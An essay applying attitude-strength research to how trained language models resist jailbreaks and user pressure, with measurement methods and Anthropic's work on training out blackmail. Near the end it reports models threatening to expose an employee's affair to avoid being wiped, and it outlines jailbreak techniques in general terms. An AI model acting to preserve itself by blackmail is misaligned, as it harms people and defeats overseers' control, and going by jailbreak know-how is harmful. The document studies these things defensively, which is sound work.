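# What makes trained dispositions resist adversarial pressure

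## Attitude strength, post-training and jailbreaks

In social psychology, attitude strength is how durable a person's attitude is and how much it affects what the person thinks and does. Psychologists have used the concept for decades to explain why some opinions survive a good counterargument while others, reported in the same words, change at the first challenge.

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to behave in particular ways, such as refusing to help build weapons or keeping to a correct answer when a user objects. People then try to argue or trick the models out of this behaviour, and sometimes succeed. Research on human attitudes suggests four factors that might explain why some behaviour holds and some doesn't: how much thought lies behind an attitude, how certain its holder is, how closely it connects to other beliefs and values,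 and whether the holder has practised defending it. Experiments on people support all four, though some more strongly than others.

### Attitudes and their strength

*Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, which can be nearly anything, such as a politician, a brand, a policy or oneself. The evaluation has a direction, for or against, and an extremity, which is its distance from neutral. Neither measures how firmly the person holds the attitude. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) gives the example of two people who both rate a necklace six out of ten but differ greatly in how firmly they hold that rating.

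Psychologists began studying attitude strength partly because attitudes often predicted behaviour poorly. In 1934 Richard LaPiere found that hotel and restaurant proprietors across the United States reported much more hostile attitudes to serving a young Chinese couple than they showed when such a couple arrived. Similar findings accumulated, and by the late 1960s some researchers doubted that attitudes were worth studying. Better measurement solved part of the problem. Fishbein and Ajzen, for instance, found in 1974 that people's attitudes to being religious predicted any single religious act poorly but predicted a total over 100 such acts very well. Attitude strength explained another part, because strong attitudes guide behaviour more reliably than weak ones.

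A strong attitude has two defining properties, durability and impact. It resists persuasion and persists over time when nobody attacks it, and it influences behaviour and how the person interprets new information. Tormala and Rucker distinguish these properties from others that only predict strength, including extremity, certainty, importance, knowledge, moral conviction, accessibility (how quickly the attitude comes to mind) and low ambivalence (few mixed feelings). Researchers often mistake a high score on one of these predictors for strength itself, but a weak attitude can also score high. In one study of difficult choices between two options, people came to view the option they had picked extremely favourably, then often dropped that view after slight negative feedback.

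Attitude researchers argued for a long time over whether the predictors rise and fall together, in which case any one of them could serve as a measure of the rest. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) reviewed the dispute and firmly concluded that the predictors are separate properties. The predictors correlate only modestly, and factor analysis, a statistical method for testing whether a set of measures reflects one underlying quantity, does not reduce them to a single factor. In experiments, a manipulation that changes people's certainty can leave their ambivalence unchanged. A high score on one predictor is therefore little evidence of a high score on the others, and an intervention that raises one may have no effect on the rest.

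Most of these properties have a structural version and a metacognitive version, which researchers also call objective and subjective measures. The structural version is the property itself, such as how many relevant facts someone can recall or how many milliseconds her opinion takes to come to mind. The metacognitive version is her perception of it, such as how knowledgeable she feels or how quickly she believes the opinion comes. The two can differ widely. For example, actual and perceived knowledge often correlate weakly, and people feel more knowledgeable when their friends know about a topic or when they have access to the internet, even with their own knowledge held constant.

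Experiments have shown that changing only what people believe about their own attitude can change how the attitude performs. This complicates an earlier argument by some researchers that the structural version of a strength property matters more than people's beliefs about it. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of changes in the field since 1995, argues that researchers can measure every strength property both structurally and through people's beliefs, and that both measures are useful. This revises an older scheme that sorted each property into one kind or the other.

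### Elaboration

Elaboration is the amount of thinking a person has done about the arguments behind an attitude. The main theory about it is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. On this theory, the effect of a persuasive message depends on whether the recipient is motivated and able to think about it. Someone who is both goes through the arguments, comes up with thoughts for and against, and forms an attitude from those thoughts. Someone who lacks either motivation or ability relies on a cue instead, such as the speaker's attractiveness.

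An experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe separates the two routes. Researchers gave people in a happy or neutral mood a message about a new brand of pen. Half the participants expected to make a decision about the pen soon, so they had a reason to read closely. Happiness made both groups like the pen more, but in different ways. Happy people who read closely had more favourable thoughts as they read, and those thoughts raised their opinion of the pen. The others took their good mood directly as a sign that they liked it.

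Two people can therefore reach the same rating in very different ways, and according to the theory, this affects how strong their attitudes are. Someone who has thought an attitude through has gone over the reasons for it and can recall them when challenged, whereas someone who liked the pen because the sun was out has no reasons to recall. Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, list elaboration among the features of the most enduring attitudes, along with accessibility, certainty, knowledge and consistency.

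Replications have had mixed results. In a classic 1983 test, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris recruited students who scored in the top or bottom third on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The students read strong or weak arguments for making undergraduates at their university take comprehensive exams. Both groups found the strong arguments better, but the gap was wider among students who enjoyed thinking, as would be expected if they read more carefully.

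Many Labs 3, a large project that repeated ten psychology experiments, ran this experiment again with 2,365 people. Strong arguments still beat weak ones, but the effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.59 to 0.033. The result that bears on the theory, a wider gap among keen thinkers, fell from 0.17 in 1983 to a value indistinguishable from zero. The replicators had used a six-item version of the need-for-cognition scale, which was less reliable than the full one, but they doubted that this alone could have erased the effect in so large a sample. The effect was still absent when they restricted the analysis to the top and bottom thirds of scorers on the scale, as in 1983.

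Petty and Cacioppo replied that the protocol had other limitations, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them in 2017. They found the original pattern with a revised protocol but not with the Many Labs 3 protocol. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated that comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. The pattern appeared again under the revised protocol, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and his co-authors had reported. Ebersole and colleagues could not show that the revised protocol did better than the Many Labs 3 one (p = 0.135), but they still recommended using it, with large samples, in future work. The most reasonable reading is that the effect exists but is small.

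All of that concerns whether people who think more respond more to the quality of arguments. The separate claim that matters for resistance is that thinking more makes the resulting attitude harder to change later. Lindenberger tested this in two experiments. Participants first read a message supporting a position and took a quiz on it, under conditions meant to vary how much they thought about the message and, separately, how much they believed they had thought. Then they read a message against the same position. Neither actual nor perceived thinking clearly increased resistance. In the second experiment, perceived thinking had a marginal effect toward less resistance.

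Lindenberger suspects that his manipulations were too weak, and two null results in a master's thesis do not outweigh an older literature that supports a link between thought and resistance. Still, they suggest that this link, which textbooks state with some confidence, can be hard to produce in an experiment.

### Certainty

Attitude certainty is a person's confidence in an attitude. It has two parts, which correlate but respond to different things. Clarity is the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness is the sense that the attitude is the right one to have. Expressing the same opinion several times mostly raises clarity. Learning that most other students agree raises a student's sense of correctness in particular, which is one of several ways social support helps sustain an attitude.

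Attitudes that people hold with certainty tend to resist persuasion, last longer and predict behaviour better. This may be partly because people who are certain usually look less carefully at new information on the topic, so a message has less chance to persuade them. Certainty is a metacognitive judgement about an attitude, which people base on whatever evidence they notice, including how the attitude has fared in earlier arguments.

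In a 2002 study, Tormala and Petty gave participants a message that opposed their views and asked them to argue against it. Every participant saw the same arguments, but the researchers led some to believe that the arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Neither group's attitudes ended up closer to the message than those of a control group that had read nothing. People who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original view, while those who believed they had resisted weak ones were only as certain as the control group. They seem to have reasoned that an opinion that survives strong arguments must be sound. Follow-up studies found this gain in certainty mainly among people who had thought hard about the message, which links certainty to elaboration.

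The same reasoning can work against the original attitude. Rucker and Petty found that people who tried to argue against a message but found little wrong with it became more certain of the *new* attitude it had given them. Resisting a message can also leave people less certain. In one experiment, students rejected a message about a campus policy from someone in a small minority. Those who thought they had rejected it because of who held the view, and considered that reason illegitimate, became less certain of their own position, even though their initial response would have looked like successful resistance to an observer.

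In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), Clarkson and colleagues proposed that certainty amplifies whatever an attitude already tends to do. This is a more serious problem for the simple view that certainty makes any attitude more resistant to change. Clearly positive or clearly negative attitudes tend to resist attack, and certainty makes them resist more. But certainty should make an ambivalent attitude, which mixes good and bad and tends to yield, even easier to change.

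To test this, researchers gave participants information about a new department store, independently varying how mixed the information was and how certain participants felt about their opinion of the store. Participants then read a persuasive message challenging that opinion. As expected, greater certainty made people with one-sided attitudes more resistant. But ambivalent people who were surer of their mixed opinion resisted *less*. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* reports this reversal in three experiments, and later research extended it to how long attitudes last.

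Confidence in one's ability to argue can backfire in another way. Albarracín and Karan describe a study of "defensive confidence", people's trust in their ability to defend their attitudes, in which participants chose articles to read about abortion and euthanasia. Those with high defensive confidence were less likely to choose articles on their own side and more likely to change their minds. Presumably they felt no need to avoid the opposing case and then found it better than they expected. Defensive confidence is different from certainty about the attitude itself, and anyone who measures "confidence" without saying which kind is likely to get confusing results.

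People sometimes defend weak attitudes vigorously. Those who feel uncertain sometimes seek out information that supports their view more eagerly than those who feel certain, apparently to reassure themselves. *Attitude Strength* also notes that a weak attitude, when threatened, can lead to more extreme behaviour than a strong one, as the person acts to restore certainty.

### Embeddedness

Embeddedness is how closely an attitude connects to a person's other beliefs, values and sense of identity. It is usually expected to make an attitude harder to change because beliefs depend on one another. William McGuire, who also founded the research on inoculation, modelled attitudes in 1960 as conclusions that people derive from networks of other beliefs in a roughly logical way. To give up a well-connected belief, a person would also have to revise the beliefs connected to it, which are themselves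 reasons to keep it. But the model also implies that when a supporting belief changes, the conclusions that depend on it shift too, so an attack on one belief can weaken others.

Psychologists have mostly studied embeddedness under the names importance, knowledge and moral conviction. Importance is how much a person cares about an attitude, and it rises when the attitude touches self-interest, core values or social identity. In one experiment, participants imagined and drew either a car accident or a holiday that went badly, and the car group afterwards rated traffic safety as more important. Important attitudes resist attack better and last longer, partly because people who care about a topic seek out information on it and process that information more deeply, which builds up knowledge and elaboration over time.

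People who can recall more relevant facts and experiences are also harder to persuade, and their behaviour matches their attitudes more closely. *Feeling* knowledgeable predicts this closer match too, whether or not the person knows much.

Moral conviction is the sense that an attitude rests on what is right or wrong, rather than on what is practical or customary. For example, someone may like an electric car because she thinks she has a duty to the planet, rather than because it saves fuel. Attitudes held with moral conviction tend to resist persuasion, last longer and lead people to sign petitions and write to politicians. As with certainty, the perception has effects of its own. Luttrell and colleagues gave people false feedback, telling some that their attitude rested on morality and others that it rested on tradition. Merely believing that their attitude was moral made people's attitudes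 match their behavioural intentions more closely.

Moral attitudes are vulnerable to moral counterarguments, however. In a 2019 experiment, Luttrell and colleagues gave participants a message against recycling that argued either from moral harm or from practical matters such as cost. Participants were swayed more by the message that matched their own reasons for supporting recycling, whether moral or practical. Research on "moral reframing" has found a similar effect in politics, where a message persuades better when it is recast in terms of the listener's own values, conservative or liberal.

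This fits a wider pattern in which messages work best when they match what an attitude is based on. In an earlier experiment, people learned to like a fictional sea animal, the lemphur, through either facts or emotional material. An encyclopedia entry with negative facts did more damage to the fact-based attitudes, while a gruesome account of a lemphur attacking someone did more damage to the feeling-based ones. *Attitude Strength* concludes that some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Tying an attitude to a value protects it against most arguments, but also lets an opponent work out which argument to use.

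### Inoculation

McGuire's work on resistance began with cultural truisms, his term for beliefs that everybody shares, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day. Participants often endorsed these beliefs in the most extreme terms the questionnaire offered, but were easily swayed when McGuire attacked them. Truisms are the clearest human case of an attitude that scores at the top of a scale but has almost no strength. Participants had never heard anyone dispute these beliefs, so they had no practice in defending them.

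McGuire modelled his remedy on vaccination. A weak dose of a virus prepares the immune system for a stronger one, and he reasoned that a weak attack on a belief, followed by a refutation, might prepare a person for a serious attack later. In classical inoculation theory, this should work for two reasons. The weak attack makes people aware that their belief is vulnerable, and the sense of threat motivates them to defend it. The refutation gives them material and practice for the defence.

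In 1961 McGuire and Papageorgis compared this procedure with giving people extra reasons to believe. Some participants defended a belief by setting out reasons in its favour, while others refuted arguments against it. When the researchers attacked the belief two days later, the participants who had practised refutation changed their minds less than those who had only given supporting reasons.

Banas and Rains pooled 54 such tests in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculation beat both supportive messages and no treatment, and it protected people about equally well whether the later attack used the arguments they had seen refuted or different ones. The meta-analysis did not support other parts of the theory. Neither more threat nor more involvement in the issue produced significantly more resistance. Protection was level at first and had declined after two weeks, whereas McGuire's successors had expected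 it to grow for a while after the treatment as people built up defences.

The most thorough study of that decline is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. It compares three kinds of inoculation. The first was a text that warned readers about a misleading petition on climate science and explained what was wrong with it. The second was *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn six common manipulation techniques by spreading invented misinformation. The third was a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants received a booster after about nine days, and the researchers retested participants after about a month.

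In the text experiment, participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet. Reading the misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84 to 80. Among people who had read the inoculation first, the average rose from 85 to 92. The table gives effect sizes for all three formats as Cohen's *d*, the difference from an untreated group in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

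| Format | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

With the text, the boosted group did better than untreated people after a month, but not significantly better than people given one dose. With the video, participants answered test questions straight after watching, and Maertens and colleagues think this quiz acted as a booster. They think the video's effect fades within two weeks without a booster.

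The video experiment also compared three kinds of booster. One repeated the original video, one only reminded people of the threat from misinformation, and one only reminded them how to spot the technique. The reminder about technique had the largest effect (0.44). Across all the experiments, the best predictor of lasting protection was how much participants remembered of the intervention. Maertens and colleagues conclude that lasting protection depends mostly on memory, and that motivation helps mainly because motivated people remember more. This is plausible and agrees with the weak results for threat in the 2010 meta-analysis. But the threat booster did not raise people's motivation, so the comparison provides limited evidence about what higher motivation would do.

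Maertens and colleagues themselves warn against taking the vaccine comparison too far, because psychological inoculation protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off faster. Researchers also disagree about what some of these interventions teach. A reanalysis using signal detection theory suggests that inoculation games make people more suspicious of news in general without making them better at telling true news from false.

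### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. It uses these weights and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The system then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

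In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. A network that gets good at this has learned a great deal about the world and about how people write. But it will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a chemistry lesson, because it has only been trained to continue text.

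Post-training is all the further training that turns such a network into an assistant. One method is fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of chosen texts, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully or declines a dangerous request. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, the answers are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained to imitate human ratings, a model that applies written principles, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

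Post-training gives a model trained dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as refusing some requests, admitting uncertainty or keeping a particular tone. The term leaves open whether the model believes or wants anything. Developers can also steer a model without changing its weights by placing a block of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. A system prompt might tell the model to discuss only a company's products. It affects the model only while it is in the text the model is processing, whereas a trained disposition is in the weights and so is present in every conversation.

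A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks place a forbidden request in fiction or role-play. Others disguise the wording, spread the request over many harmless-looking steps, or use odd strings of characters found by computer search. Adversarial pressure is a broader term for any input meant to move a model away from a trained disposition, including a user repeatedly insisting that a correct answer is wrong. Such insistence is much like the counter-messages in persuasion experiments. Disguised requests and odd strings have no obvious human equivalent, because when they work, they do so without giving the model any reason to change its answer.

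Durability also means something different for models. A person who loses an argument may leave with a new attitude, but a model that gives way in a conversation normally keeps the same weights. It starts the next conversation with the same dispositions unless the system carries over some record of the first. A lasting change requires further training, which anyone who can download the model's weights can do, including people who want to remove its refusals.

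## Four predictions about trained models and how to test them

Psychologists measure resistance by recording a person's attitude, attacking it, and recording it again. Researchers can do the same with a model, with more control, because they choose its training and can repeat an attack thousands of times on identical copies. They can therefore test all four explanations, provided they measure resistance well.

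### Measuring resistance

The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a model to do what it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies actually count the share of harmful requests that the model eventually answers, so the rate depends on how many tries each request gets. In one published comparison they describe, a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new attack had 392 sampled answers per request to choose from and the established one had a single answer. More tries raise the score of almost any attack, so a fair test allows the same number for every model.

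Researchers measure how models respond to argument and insistence with the flip rate, the share of cases in which a model changes its first answer to the one a challenger pushes. A single flip rate counts good changes together with bad ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates "unsupported yielding", where a model drops a correct answer without new information from the user, from "rational updating", where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. *FIGS* (2026) applied an existing flip metric to 55 conversations in which the user gave valid new evidence and the model should have revised its position. The metric recorded a flip in 25 of them, and a more detailed judge found nothing wrong with the model's conduct in 14 of those 25.

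Models also change their answers when someone just asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replayed each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with that line deleted, and measured the difference in how often the model changed its answer (the flip rate). The effect depended heavily on the kind of objection. On 240 short moral scenarios, GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a rise of 13 points for stated opinions and 22 for mild disputes. Across ten models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under disputes (−0.01), so a test that uses only one kind of pressure can't support a general claim about resistance.

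A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model refuses. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, selects among trained models using a score that is high only when a model both resists harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful. A low flip rate can likewise come from a model failing to update on good evidence.

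### The predictions

If elaboration works in models as it does in people, behaviour should resist pressure better when the training data explains the reasons for it than when a model learns it from examples alone. Reasoning that a model writes out when someone challenges it needs a separate test. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes close to the right design. It compares models trained on refusals alone, on rationales alone and on both, using equal numbers of examples at sizes from 256 to 2,048. Models trained on rationales alone consistently refused fewer harmless requests. A test of resistance would attack the same three groups of models.

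Rationales are usually longer than bare refusals, though, so equal numbers of examples still mean unequal amounts of text. The test therefore needs another group of models trained on padding of the same length that gives no reasons. In a related experiment, Huang and Zhang varied the text of a model's earlier answer in a conversation and found that filler with a claim of careful deliberation but no argument gave much of the protection of a real rationale. The elaboration prediction fails if models trained on reasons give way as often as models trained on bare refusals or on padding.

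The certainty prediction is that models should flip less often on answers they are confident in. Researchers can measure a model's confidence structurally, by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or by reading the probability it assigns to that answer. They can also ask the model how sure it is, which corresponds to the metacognitive measures in research on people. The two kinds of measure may disagree, so researchers should report which they used.

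Confidence is hard to assign at random, so most tests will compare questions on which the same model is more or less confident. Those questions should be alike in topic and difficulty, and the researchers should analyse correct and incorrect first answers separately. They also need the replay without an objection, because a model that gives each of two answers half the time will often change its answer even when nobody objects, and the raw flip rate would then seem to confirm the prediction. If flips caused by the objection are as common among confident answers as among unsure ones, the prediction is wrong.

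If embeddedness matters, behaviour tied to a model's wider beliefs and persona (the character it presents, including its apparent values) should last longer under adversarial pressure than an isolated rule. To test this, researchers could train one group of models on texts that state a rule and connect it to facts, values and a character who would follow it. They could train a second group on texts that state the rule equally often but surround it with the same amount of unrelated text. They should also check that the training created a connection, for instance by testing whether changing the supporting value changes the behaviour.

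In people, an attitude based on a value resists most arguments but is more vulnerable to arguments that appeal to the same value. A test on models therefore needs both kinds of argument, and researchers should say beforehand what they expect from each. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by saying that the attack appealed to the value. The clearest evidence against the prediction would be an isolated rule that resisted attacks unrelated to the value just as well as a disposition based on that value.

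The inoculation prediction is that earlier training on attacks should protect a model, including against attacks it has not seen. To test this, researchers can train one group of models on attacks paired with the right response, and a comparison group on an equal number of plain harmful requests with refusals, much as McGuire compared refutation with supportive arguments. They also have to withhold whole families of attack from training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 disguised harmful requests and tests on 100 others "in the same format", which shows whether protection extends to new requests, but not whether it extends to new attacks. If the models trained on attacks do no better than the comparison group on the withheld families, the prediction fails for unseen attacks, even if those models resist the familiar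 ones perfectly.

### Making the groups comparable

All four tests need groups that differ in only one respect. For example, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two versions of a model with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same post-training data. One version learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. The paper also compares two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and the patterns were similar. But those models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so that comparison alone could not have shown which difference was responsible.

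Each group needs several training runs, because training involves chance. The models studied in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) include twelve made by applying one post-training recipe to three base models, four times each with different random seeds. The paper reports that models with the same training fail on different attacks, so a difference between two single models could be luck.

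The groups should also behave alike before anyone applies pressure, and matching their refusal rates does not ensure this. A test that always takes the most probable next token produces only one of a model's many possible replies. Two models can therefore both refuse on the test even if harmful replies are nearly impossible for one and fairly likely for the other.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured this hidden probability in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. For each of 100 harmful requests, they traced the likely continuations of the model's reply, up to a fixed length, and summed the probability of those a judge rated harmful. Four small open models never gave a harmful answer when always choosing the most probable token, but the harmful share was 0.4% in two Qwen models and 21% in a Mistral model.

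The order reversed under attack. When Kapoor and colleagues put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the most effective template for each, the harmful share reached 91% in both Qwen models and 78% in the Mistral model. The hidden probability is therefore a better baseline than a count of refusals, but it can't replace testing with attacks. Like people's truisms, the Qwen models looked very secure until someone challenged them.

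### Resistance or general suspicion

Extra safety training can raise refusals in two ways. The model may get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

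c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.645 and z(5%) is about −1.645. d′ measures discrimination, and higher is better. c measures how readily the model refuses in general. It is zero when the model makes both kinds of error at the same rate, and negative when the model leans towards refusal.

An invented example shows why both are necessary:

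| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| After extra training | 99% | 20% | 3.17 | −0.74 |

The training cuts harmful answers from 5% to 1%, but it does so by making the model refuse more readily overall. The model now refuses four times as many harmless requests and is slightly worse at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

To apply this to resistance, researchers need both harmful and harmless requests that look like attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) supplies 2,000 harmful requests in the style of jailbreaks and 210 harmless ones that resemble them. Researchers can then calculate d′ once for plain requests and once for attack-style requests. A resistant model's d′ falls little between the two. Suppose two models both refuse 80% of harmful attack-style requests, but one refuses 10% of the harmless lookalikes and the other refuses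 40%. They have the same attack success rate, but their d′ values are 2.12 and 1.09, because the second model is partly refusing anything that looks like an attack.

Real models show the same split between discrimination and suspicion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it shifted in the same direction in every model. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. More explicit instructions also made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve discrimination.

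The method is limited because its formulas assume that a model's internal evidence of harm varies equally for harmful and harmless requests. The formulas also give infinite values when a refusal rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so Gupta and Tanwisuth apply a small correction to the counts. Because d′ depends on how hard the requests are, researchers should compare models only on the same set of requests.

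Research on inoculating people against misinformation faced the same question of whether the training improves judgment or only raises suspicion. One reanalysis found that it only made people more suspicious. But *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Training a model on attacks should likewise have to make it better at telling attacks from legitimate requests without making it more suspicious overall.

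### Refusals that come from a filter

Many AI products combine a model with separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. A refusal from a filter is not evidence about the model's own disposition. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes blocks by Anthropic's safety classifiers from refusals by the model itself, but the software labels both "refusal". Another field can name the classifier's policy area, but it is sometimes empty.

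The reply may also come from a different model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can have the system pass a blocked request to another model, which may then keep handling the conversation for about an hour. A researcher who overlooked this could attribute one model's resistance to another.

Filters can also change a product's refusal rate when the model stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and later retrained the classifier that blocked them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anyone who compared the product before and after would have seen a large change in behaviour that had nothing to do with the model's training.

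Researchers can also make the opposite error, testing a model alone and drawing conclusions about a product. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten attack methods with filters in place and found that nearly all of them could be detected by at least one filter. For someone deciding whether a product is safe, the whole system is the right thing to test. The four predictions concern trained dispositions, so their tests need a model without filters, or records that show which component refused.

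### The judge that scores the answers

Attack studies produce too many answers for people to read, so most use an automated judge, often another language model, to decide which answers are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. For some attacks, much of the apparent success came from the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very many tries went from the highest success rate to the lowest after correction for answers wrongly judged harmful.

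This probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. The human labellers saw only answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes easy cases such as plain refusals. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on 400 answers that included refusals, and the best agreed with people 92% of the time. On a harder set without refusals, however, more than a third of the attacks that one widely used method counted as successful had failed according to the human labels.

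Judge errors do the most harm when they differ between the groups being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems on which attacks actually succeed 50% of the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On one system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The elaboration test is especially vulnerable to this problem because a model trained on reasons may write longer, more explanatory refusals, which a judge may misread more often than short ones.

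To correct for this, researchers can have people label a sample of answers from every group and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. They can then subtract the false-alarm rate from the measured success rate and divide the result by the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. In the example, 0.30 divided by 0.60 gives the true figure of 50% in both cases.

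## Teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios in which AI models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained this behaviour out of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's shorter summary of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in the test, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Several of the experiments compare training on correct behaviour with training on correct behaviour plus the reasons for it. These comparisons are the main test so far of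 the elaboration prediction, which is that a disposition holds better when the training data includes the reasons for it.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Both models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so their pretraining data didn't include them. Kutasov and colleagues scored the models on honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. The pressure comes from the situation rather than from anyone arguing with the model or disguising a request. The model has a strong goal, such as serving American interests, and an unethical way to pursue it.

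### Right actions, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on scenarios much like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did not misbehave. Training on these transcripts cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which contained more reasoning about ethics. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they enlarged the dataset to 85 million tokens. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples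 does not explain the difference.

Two excerpts in the report show how the responses differed. Without the extra instructions, a model that diagnoses faults in ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". With them, a model tempted to alter performance data considers its obligations, notes that the change would falsify records, and calls the metric it is judged by inadequate. It then plans to object through proper channels. Both excerpts contain a reason, so the experiment compares a little ethical reasoning with a lot. The second excerpt also shows something the model can do instead of misbehaving, which may help with or without reasons.

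### Advice for people in dilemmas

Training a model on near-copies of a test may teach it only to pass the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a figure because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It asks what caused an earlier incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests that automation might act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse.

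The advice data draws on Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the constitution explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. To make the dataset, the researchers split the constitution into sections. For each section, they had Claude invent a dilemma, draft the user's message and revise it. Claude then answered the message under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote its answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

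Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour on the honeypots after each kind of training.

| Further training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, correct actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
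| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the user's message | – | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

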